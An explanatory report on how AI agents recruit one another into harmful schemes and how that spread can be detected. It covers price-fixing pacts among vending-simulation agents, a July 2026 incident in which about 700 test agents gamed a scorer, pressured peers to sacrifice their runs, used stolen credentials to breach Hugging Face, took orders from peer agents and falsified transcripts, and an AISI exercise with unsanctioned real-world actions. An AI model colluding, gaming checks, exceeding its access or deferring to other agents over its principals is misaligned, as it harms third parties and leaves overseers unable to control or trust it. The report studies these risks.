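# How AI agents can recruit other agents into harmful schemes, and how the spread can be detected

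## What it means for one AI agent to recruit another

An AI agent recruits another when it deliberately gets the other agent to take part in a scheme, meaning a course of action that harms others or that the people or organisations behind the agents did not authorise. Recruitment is a topic in multi-agent security, a young field that deals with threats that arise when AI systems interact. It has become a more practical concern as companies run large numbers of agents and let them exchange messages and files.

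### Agents and the channels between them

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a messaging channel. A language model alone only takes in text and produces more text, so developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads the text it is given and writes a command or a message, other software carries that out, and the result comes back as new text for the model to read. The model's context is everything it has to read when it acts, including its instructions, the messages so far and the results its tools have returned. Unless it tampers with the model itself, one agent can change what another does next only by changing that context. The operator's orders and a stranger's suggestions both arrive there as text, and the model has to work out which to follow.

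An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word in the same way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They reserve "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the line between agents and ordinary software is not always clear.

Suppose a bakery chain, the principal, has an agent that buys its flour. The agent's context contains an instruction to buy twenty tonnes a month at the best price, the mills' price lists, last month's orders and any incoming messages. A rival chain's purchasing agent sends it a message proposing that neither of them bid above 40 cents a kilo, so that the mills have to lower their prices. Such an agreement would hurt the mills and break competition law in many countries, and neither chain asked for it.

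Such a proposal can reach another agent in several ways. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a research agenda for the field, defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that interact through direct channels or by modifying a shared environment. Direct channels are becoming standard. Google and its partners, for example, have released a protocol, Agent2Agent, meant to give agents from different vendors a common language. A shared environment can be as simple as a folder. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two research agents shared a forum, a leaderboard and a file workspace, and each could read anything the other wrote there. Many agents also keep notes after a session ends and read them back into context later, so a message can affect an agent long after the conversation in which it arrived.

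Older software couldn't be recruited this way. A purchasing program with a fixed interface, for example, has no field for an invitation to join a scheme. Schroeder de Witt attributes much of the new risk to free-form communication, which agents need to handle unforeseen tasks but which also lets through requests that nobody anticipated.

### The five steps

Recruitment can be broken into five steps: contact, appeal, the target's decision, its contribution, and its recruitment of other agents. An attempt can fail at any step.

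Contact means that the recruiter, the agent trying to bring another in, finds a target and gets text into its context. This is easy for the two flour buyers because they both use the mills' ordering portal, which carries messages. It can be the hardest step when operators intend to keep their agents apart.

The appeal gives the target a reason to join. In a case similar to the bakery one, the testing company Andon Labs had several models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. All of them were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. The other models agreed. An appeal can also be a lie or a threat, and it can be made gradually. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports that one agent can move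 another towards progressively more extreme beliefs through conversation.

The target's decision consists of the reply it writes and the actions it takes after reading the appeal, which either go along with the proposal or do not. Calling this a decision implies nothing about experience or will. Many agents write out their reasoning before acting, which gives some evidence of why they act as they do. In another vending simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined a chance to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The testers' account, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, attributes refusals of this kind to fear of a penalty and contrasts them with those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cited ethics and integrity. The difference could matter a good deal, because an agent that refuses for fear of punishment may agree when it sees no chance of being punished.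 Recognising a wrong does not always stop an agent either. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the later Claude Opus 5 observed that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but still proposed similar coordination.

A target that agrees to a scheme has not yet contributed to it. Contributing means doing what the scheme needs, which here is bidding 40 cents when the mill asks for 45. Agents often agree and then don't contribute, so counting agreements overstates how many schemes are running. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Sol broke the pact it had proposed as soon as the others accepted the price floor, cutting its own price to $2.14. A recruiter may have no interest in carrying out the scheme it proposes, because it can gain,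 as Sol stood to, by undercutting rivals who keep to the agreement.

Onward recruiting begins when the bakery's agent, now in the ring, writes to a third chain. A target that joins and brings in nobody still counts as a recruit under the definition, but onward recruiting lets a scheme grow without further effort from whoever started it. Whether the scheme grows or dies out depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that each recruited agent brings in.

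### What recruitment is not

The definition depends on the word "deliberately", which is awkward to apply to software. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a system only where doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Suppose the rival's agent answers each objection with a new argument and drops the subject once the target has agreed. By this test its influence is deliberate, because "it is trying to bring the other agent in" predicts its messages better than any other short description. Smith and colleagues similarly study strategic influence and exclude the influence that agents have on one another without aiming at it. They also point out that influence is often benign, as when one agent corrects another's mistake, so recruitment covers only deliberate influence towards a scheme.

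Ordinary delegation is the thing most easily mistaken for recruitment. The difference is authority, which the wording of a message may not show. In the second phase of Project Vend, a trial in which an agent called Claudius ran a shop, Anthropic added an AI "CEO". If the bakery chain had such a manager, and it told the flour agent to spend five per cent less, it would be delegating, because the principal had given it a role that covers such orders. If it told the flour agent to join the ring, it would be recruiting, however routine the order sounded. The distinction is less clear when an instruction changes on the way. Hammond and colleagues warn that goals can become distorted as they pass along a chain of delegation, so "spend less" might reach the fourth agent as "agree a ceiling with the competition". The mills would suffer just the same, even though no agent had set out to recruit another.

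An agent can imitate others without receiving a message. Suppose the portal shows recent bids, and the bakery's agent bids 40 because it sees that the others did. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar pattern in games about shared resources such as fishing grounds, where one agent's overuse often leads the others to take more until the stock collapses. A recruiter can exploit imitation by pointing to the agents that have already joined, but imitation can also happen without a recruiter.

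Infection works through copied instructions. A mill's invoice might contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to cap its bids and paste the same instruction into its next message. An agent that obeys passes the instruction on as it would carry out any other, without trying to persuade anyone. Hammond and colleagues cite several laboratory demonstrations, including one by Lee and Tiwari in which compromised agents automatically forwarded malicious text to others. The chain may well start with a deliberate author, often a human attacker, but the agents in the middle are carriers. Infection becomes harder to distinguish from recruitment when a carrier starts to rephrase the instruction to suit each reader.

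Agents can also collude without any of them persuading the others. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition. The researchers inferred that the algorithms had adapted to one another and arrived at higher prices. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, describes a Wharton study in which trading agents fixed prices in simulated markets.

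In this literature, "spontaneous" can mean either that no agent asked another or only that no human suggested the idea. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which models used a message channel to negotiate and enforce price floors, though nothing in their prompts suggested collusion. The post calls these cartels spontaneous, which is accurate in the second sense. But when one bidder proposes a floor and another accepts it, the exchange includes an appeal and a decision, so it is recruitment by the definition used here.

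### Blame and detection

These distinctions matter because different cases need different remedies. Suppose the mills want to recover their losses. Hammond and colleagues note that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and that case law so far gives little guidance on what users and developers ought to expect of an agent. Even with that settled, a court would have to divide responsibility among several agents' principals. If there was recruitment, the court can identify two acts, since one firm's agent solicited and the other firm's agent agreed. If the cause was an infected invoice, the court would look instead at whoever planted the line and whoever let unchecked invoices into the agent's context. If the agents colluded tacitly, there may be no culpable act, and existing law may not forbid the outcome.

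One technical method for dividing responsibility among agents compares what happened with what would have happened had a given agent behaved differently. This fails when several agents could have done the recruiting. If ten agents were each ready to make the same proposal, removing any one of them changes nothing, so none is assigned any blame. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging an agent's marginal effect over every order in which the group could have assembled, which would give each of the ten a tenth of the blame. Schroeder de Witt raises the more basic objection that methods of this kind assume cooperative aims, known rewards and honest participation, whereas a malicious agent may disguise its part.

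The method of detection also depends on which of these is happening. A monitor, meaning a program or model that reads agents' messages or actions and flags suspicious ones, may find recruitment in the message log, because an appeal and a reply have to pass between the agents in some form. Copied instructions leave the same text in many places, so a search for repeats may find them. Imitation and tacit collusion leave no trace in the messages and can be detected only from the pattern of bids. Delegation causes the opposite problem by filling the log with requests from one agent to another. Without information about which agents may instruct which, a monitor will either raise constant false alarms or end up letting requests through.

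### Why testing agents one at a time can miss it

When Hammond and colleagues wrote their survey in early 2025, developers built and tested AI systems in isolation. They argue that a system can behave as intended by itself and still contribute to serious harm as part of a network. In a small experiment, they trained one model on American driving conventions, under which traffic pulls to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which it pulls to the left. Unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each model followed the rules it had learned. The survey also describes work by Jones and colleagues, who split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together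 they succeeded 43% of the time.

Neither result is a case of recruitment, because the first was an accident and in the second a human divided up the work. But they do show that testing agents individually is not enough to predict how a group of them will behave, which is also why Schroeder de Witt treats multi-agent security as a separate field.

Single-agent tests are useful here. A tester can put a scripted invitation into the bakery agent's context and see whether it accepts, and can easily repeat this test of the decision step many times. But a fixed script can't respond to the agent's objections. Smith and colleagues let their influencing agent continue after a refusal, and in their research setting they found that shorter conversations substantially understated how much influence it could exert. An agent tested alone with a script also never encounters a group that has already joined,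 and it has no other agents to recruit. Testing the two flour buyers together may be commercially difficult because they may come from different developers. Hammond and colleagues expect that firms would need to coordinate to test such pairs, and that concerns about trade secrets could stop them.

The same survey described the idea of groups of advanced agents forming dangerous goals of their own as speculative and reported no known real examples. Seventeen months later, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had met on an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents.

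Smith and colleagues explicitly instructed their agents to persuade, deceive or coerce, so their results are much better evidence of what agents can do than of what agents are inclined to do. The market simulations are better evidence of inclination. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in one simulation, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. But a model that believes its customers are simulated may behave differently with real ones. For each of the five steps, we therefore need to ask whether anyone has observed it, and whether agents took it unprompted, on an experimenter's instructions, or so far only in a mathematical model.

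## The July 2026 incident in which 700 agents joined an attack

About 700 agents running in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were among about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated collective of agents attacking without authorisation.

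Much of the public evidence on how the agents influenced one another comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

### A request for help

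The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden string called the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs the flaw doesn't allow this, so an agent with one of those tasks can't succeed by the permitted method. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these runs from 7 July, and many lasted for days. It meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. But the sandboxes all fetched software packages from one shared service, where agents could see traces of what the others were doing.

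One stuck agent, which later took the name PHASEONE10841, discovered that it could create folders on this service and that other agents could read the folders' names. Seven hours later it had concluded that its task was impossible. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July it created a folder whose name pleaded for ideas. It asked for help with its own task and did not propose a scheme to anyone.

Other agents found the folder and began replying in the same way. Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise that the others had followed its example, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. The early messages were so terse that an outsider would struggle to follow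 them, but agents seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests this was because most of the agents were copies of the same model, or similar ones, working on similar tasks.

OpenAI's agents had done this before. On 12 May, during training, one left a note on the same service asking others to upload a file it needed, and over the following weeks such notes grew into an earlier board. OpenAI wiped that board when it rebuilt the service in early July, but didn't grasp its significance. By then, the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model behind most of the July activity had trained while the earlier board existed, so the July agents may have been repeating something their training had rewarded.

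### A mistake about the scorer

Within an hour of the first message, an agent called c03220 proposed a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Another agent later confirmed that the method worked. This could have ended the incident because, as METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent that submitted a calculated flag would have passed.

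The agents didn't know that. They had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag another way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, because the evidence was now in its transcript. From then on, the agents spent much of their work on the board finding out how the scorer operated and how to fool it.

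About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget (the amount of computation it could use before its run ended). METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. PHASEONE[big], itself poisoned, began organising the other agents and reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts".

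PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it wrote roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%, and some agents may have ignored the assignments they received. Even so, PHASEONE[big]'s assignments reached a substantial part of a population of hundreds, though it had no authority over the other agents.

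### Recruiters and the agents they asked to fail

The group could learn some things only through what METR calls self-risking experiments, in which an agent risked failing its own task. Some of these experiments studied the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. The agent could not use what such an experiment revealed, but it could leave behind a program that reported to the others through a board. That program might interfere with the scoring and make the agent fail. Other experiments required an agent to crash the software it had to break into, in the hope that an easier version would load in its place. If that didn't happen, the agent was almost certain to fail.

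The first agents to try the reporting program did so without a recruiter. An agent known as 49903 suggested the program on 9 July, and several agents near the end of their budgets quickly tried it. Agent 49903 prepared one too, but decided the risk to its own task was too high and deleted it minutes before submitting. Interest then faded.

PHASEONE[big] revived the project by assigning long-running agents to run it and find volunteers. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. Several attempts on 10 July produced nothing. Early on 11 July the recruiters recruited URI23816B, and a dozen or more agents offered it suggestions and files. After URI23816B submitted, its program sent back the start of the command that launched the scorer. Later agents used this to target their own experiments more precisely.

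An agent called KAM1196A promised to crash its program, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, pressed it to go ahead. According to METR's reconstruction of the message from two fragments, ARVO36861B argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that KAM1196A had made a commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It ended with "We'll honor." METR did not confirm that KAM1196A went through with the experiment.

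EARLY[big] was also poisoned, but it had more to lose because it still had a very large budget. It worried that stopping now would help the team but give up "our chance". Other agents told it to sacrifice its run immediately, and it came to agree: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR found this exchange late in the investigation and couldn't establish what happened next.

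In both cases the persuasion depended on the mistaken belief about the scorer. A poisoned agent had lost nothing, and could have submitted its calculated flag and passed. ARVO36861B's message appears to ask KAM1196A to submit a deliberately wrong answer instead, so the assurance that this wouldn't lower its score was false. ARVO36861B probably wasn't lying, since the belief was common on the board. But the assurance made the sacrifice seem like almost no loss, and we can't tell how either agent would have answered if it had known it would lose a pass.

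KAM1196A and EARLY[big] show that agents agreed, but not that they contributed, as with the vending-machine pacts. Other cases provide better evidence of contribution. An agent called 62370 urged another, 53927, to try an action that might crash it permanently. 53927 accepted, announced the experiment to the board and was not heard from again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test, and METR found that 53927's transcript ends right after it. In another case, an agent gave a volunteer the go-ahead on condition that it accept "permadeath". The volunteer, which believed it had been poisoned, decided to proceed.

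METR describes several runs that ended this way but doesn't report how many there were, or how many agents a recruiter approached and failed to recruit. The cases therefore show that agents recruited one another into acting against their own tasks, but we can't tell from them how often an attempt succeeded.

### How agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort to understand the scorer. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset of test runs on the company's site and asked the board whether anyone had login credentials. The next morning an agent called 38148c found credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them. For the rest of that day a minority of agents tried to access private datasets, with little success.

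Early on 11 July, 38148c found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. Before that post, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, and within hours more than 90% were. Over the next two days, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code, and some learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

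The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them took part only briefly. They make up more than two-thirds of the 700 or so participants, and most of the rest were newcomers that joined the attack very soon after finding the board. The total of 700 also includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as searching for exposed credentials.

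To find out why agents joined, METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of the 100 agents that started in the busiest hour, 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. The analysts could record more than one reason for each agent.

| Reason the agent expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
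| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The analysts judged that the main reason for joining was to learn about the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and to find solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. Both accounts can be true of many agents, since most expressed both motives. METR also notes that an agent could want other agents' records in order to learn about the scorer.

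Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment. The others had read that a way in existed and concluded that it could help them with a problem they already had, so most were not recruited in the way KAM1196A was. Some agents did issue general calls to join. MARB051, for example, dropped its earlier project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board for organising the attack. But a general call is a much weaker form of recruitment than a message that answers one agent's doubts, so it would be wrong to describe the incident as 700 successful recruitments.

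The table could still understate the influence of other agents, because it includes only the reasons that agents wrote down. An agent influenced by seeing hundreds of others attack may have written only about the scorer. Occasionally an agent stated the influence explicitly. One noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents were also often vague about the benefit they expected. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators, hoped that old logs might contain something new and added that it had the budget to "help broader ecosystem".

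### Taking orders from other agents

After joining, many agents deferred to the coordinators. JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, divided the attack into parts and assigned agents to them. When JAN183411 asked everyone to hold off while it prepared to copy a dataset, one agent reasoned that it should wait for permission.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest example of an order changing an agent's course. An agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that its task didn't cover someone else's real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent dropped its objection: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" It treated the message as permission, although the message didn't address its objection and came from another agent in the same test, which had no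 right to authorise anything. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work in teams contributed to this kind of behaviour.

An agent couldn't be sure who had sent an order, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. By METR's count, 19 agents had published keys by the end of that day, and 429 messages had been signed. The signatures could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was entitled to give orders. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

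The attack was already fading by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysts identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Refusals and a veto

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR ran classifiers over a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found frequent statements of this kind, and no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Recognising this led very few agents to change course. METR describes one agent that found another agent's malicious uploads, judged them to be an attack and decided not to take part. A different agent kept attacking but refrained from rebooting or deleting the company's servers.

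OpenAI found a few more refusals. One agent read on the board that others had got into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither investigation includes a total count of refusals. Fewer than 10% of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, so no more than that share of the group refused, and some of those who stayed out may have been busy with other projects.

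Objections could stop a plan when an agent asked for them. One agent noticed that a system the group had broken into held email credentials, and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. Unsure whether this was appropriate, it described the plan on the board, flagged it as possible social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and asked the team for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan for that reason, and the first agent accepted the decision, writing "Clear VETO, do not email. Good."

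The first agent said the veto came from 38148C, apparently the same agent that had found the stolen credentials and the way into the servers. 38148C seems to have considered it acceptable to break into a company's computers but not to deceive a person. A single "no" from a peer stopped the email, just as a single "GO" had overcome the other agent's doubts. But the veto procedure offered little protection when agents used it carelessly. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

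No agent took its concerns to a human, though METR's search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered alerting someone. One reasoned that its task didn't include reporting exposed credentials. Others saw no easy way to reach anybody and didn't look for one.

### How much of this was influence

The incident is hard to interpret mainly because the agents on the board were not typical. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Its peers may then have supplied a justification for something it was inclined to do anyway. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger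 reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up there.

The rate of over 90% therefore applies to at most about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents, and those agents had largely selected themselves. METR also had no comparison group, because OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. We don't know how many of these agents would have attacked Hugging Face if each had found the way in by itself.

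This objection is weaker for the experiments in which agents risked their own runs. An agent trying to pass its test has its own reason to attack a company that might hold information about the scorer, but much less reason to wreck its own run. KAM1196A tried to delay and then gave in, and the recruiter's message is the most obvious explanation for the change. Those few exchanges are therefore better evidence that one agent influenced another than the fact that hundreds of agents joined the attack.

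About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things, and never meant to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Copies of one model tend to respond to the same news in the same way, so several hundred of them joining within hours is weaker evidence of how agents in general would respond than the same number of independent decisions would be. A group with a more even mix of models might have split over whether to join.

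OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It later tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency can fall more than 100-fold with the system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the July behaviour is a poor guide to what customers' agents do. But the test covered only readiness to break into systems, so an agent that scored low might still go along with a recruiter who asked for something less obviously forbidden.

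### Reliability of the investigation

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), too long for METR to read by hand. It delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. The investigators checked what they could and caught several errors, including an early draft figure that left out a large amount of data. They also found that Sol often described events from the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For instance, an account of a malicious code submission did not make clear that the submission was malicious. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule out that it had.

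The investigators had no time to inspect the classifications behind the reasons in the table, so the gap between 97 and 25 is informative, but a gap of a few points would not be. The message counts are more reliable because they come from stored text and fixed search patterns. METR also linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its collection, so it is unlikely to have missed a large group of participants.

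OpenAI could redact the report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The report paraphrases much of the rest, including the reasoning of the agent that stayed out of the attack. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

### Two readings of the incident

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind it, alongside cheating on tests, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. OpenAI concedes that its agents are not discerning enough about whom they work with. Its technical report calls the case an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

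Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, is more pessimistic. Six months earlier, the cheating researchers knew about involved single agents, such as one that edited the checks on its own work. Compared with that, she wrote, the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that agents will soon be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and could recruit newer, more capable models into the group.

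On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. This bears on the forecast because it shows that a group's work can outlast its members and be useful to a different model. But OpenAI doesn't report that anyone asked those agents for help, and they seem to have found the tools without being recruited. The earlier group also lacked much of what Cotra's scenario requires. Its goal was to pass a test, and METR found that its members only rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying hard to be stealthy, but she thinks they easily could have been if humans had been the ones they were trying to fool.

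The combination of hard or broken tasks, long runs and shared services may be less rare than OpenAI suggested. Each is common wherever companies test or use agents, and a second organisation found agents cooperating without permission in the same month.

### Agents cooperating across test runs in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

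One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. The agent made this appeal without being instructed to seek partners. It is less clear whether the appeal recruited anyone, because later agents could have used what they found without being influenced by the offer to collaborate.

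AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, much as in ExploitGym. But agents also overstepped in some runs where the intended solution was available. AISI stresses that it saw few events under unusual conditions, and it can't yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world. The case is much smaller than OpenAI's, but it shows that agents built by a second developer will look for partners unprompted, so the behaviour isn't limited to the one research model that dominated the attack on Hugging Face.

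## What an agent gains by recruiting others

PHASEONE10841 asked other agents for ideas because it couldn't finish its task alone, and the vending agents proposed price floors to increase their bank balances. But recruiting takes effort, and an attempt can fail or backfire. An agent that pursues its goal competently will therefore tend to recruit only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the effort and risk.

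### The recruiting calculation

Approaching a target pays when

pv > c + qL

Here p is the chance that the target joins and does its part, and v is what a recruit is worth to the recruiter. The recruiter gives up c to make the approach, q is the chance that someone catches the recruiter, and L is what the recruiter loses if caught.

Some of these quantities are unusual for an AI agent. The effort of recruiting, c, may be no more than sending a short message. L is hard to estimate because nobody can fine or imprison an agent. It can lose its score or the rest of its run, so an agent near the end of its budget has little to lose. If training rewards runs in which recruiting helped, the trained model will recruit more often, whether or not it calculates any of these quantities.

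Suppose a recruit earns the recruiter a reward b of 10, the chance of success is 0.15, and the expected cost, c + qL, is 2.2. With a flat reward, v is also 10. The expected gain is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is less than the expected cost, so the approach isn't worthwhile.

A recruiter may also earn a commission on its recruits' recruits. Each recruit brings in R further agents, and the original recruiter receives a share f of the reward for each of them, f² for each agent they bring in, and so on down the chain. The value of a recruit, v, becomes b + bfR + b(fR)² + ..., which equals b/(1 − fR) as long as fR is below 1. If f is 0.5 and R is 1.2, v rises to 25 and the expected gain to 3.75, which makes the same approach worthwhile at the same odds and risk.

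| Reward rule | Value of a recruit (v) | Expected gain (pv) | More than 2.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | 10 | 1.5 | No |
| Commission on one further level | 16 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Commission on every further level | 25 | 3.75 | Yes |
| Commission on every level, taken out of each recruiter's own earnings | 12.5 | 1.875 | No |

The last row shows why somebody outside the chain has to pay. If each recruiter passes half of what it receives to the agent above it, only the founder keeps the full 25, because it has nobody above it. With a sponsor, each new recruit can trigger payments totalling up to 20. The sponsor could instead offer a flat 20 per recruit, for an expected gain of 3. For the same money, commission is a stronger incentive than the flat payment only when R is above 1, because only then do later levels contain more recruits than earlier ones.

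### Where the formula breaks down

If f is 0.5 and R is 2, the sum grows without limit and the formula gives a recruit infinite value. A real recruit's value is finite because the supply of targets runs out. This limit matters well before the last target joins. The final recruiters can expect no commission, so for them v is back to 10 and an approach isn't worth making. If everyone can foresee that, the recruiters one level up can't expect commission either, and by the same reasoning nobody should start recruiting. Chains of this kind therefore depend on recruiters not knowing how close they are to the end.

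R also depends on what recruiters expect of one another. In the example, an approach is worthwhile only if R is above about 0.64. If agents expect their recruits to stay passive, they won't recruit, and that expectation comes true. If they expect each recruit to bring in one more, recruiting is worthwhile. The same agents with the same rewards could therefore settle into either pattern.

The risk of getting caught grows with each target a recruiter approaches. If 15% of approaches succeed, a recruiter needs to approach eight targets to gain 1.2 recruits on average. If each target has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the eight will. A recruiter that has built a working group by its eighth approach also has more to lose than it did at its first.

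A simpler flaw in paying per recruit is that a recruiter can invent recruits. A fake recruit always joins, never reports anyone, and still earns the recruiter the reward. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem closely because people have run such recruiting schemes on a large scale.

### The balloon challenge

In 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and challenged teams to find them all. In *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) explain how their team from MIT won. They allotted $4,000 to each balloon. The person who found it received $2,000, whoever had recruited the finder received $1,000, the next person up the chain received $500, and so on. Because the amount halves at each step, the total stays below $4,000 however long the chain is.

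Almost 4,400 people joined in about 36 hours before the challenge began, and the team found all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes. Participants recruited an average of 0.93 other people each, or 0.80 counting those who signed up alone and recruited nobody. Chains with an average that low tend to die out, but the team grew because it had 845 separate chains and a few people recruited many others. The largest chain reached 602 people. Recruiting can also be worthwhile when the average is below 1. Using 0.93 in the example above makes a recruit worth 18.7, which is enough to cover the cost.

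The payments probably helped. Pickard and colleagues cite an earlier newsletter campaign that also rewarded referrals, where each person who passed on the invitation brought in only 0.26 subscribers on average. But the balloon hunt had a deadline of a few days, and the team didn't try a different payment rule, so we can't separate the effect of the rule from the excitement of the contest. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) describes a later innovation contest that borrowed the idea to encourage people to tell distant acquaintances as well as friends.

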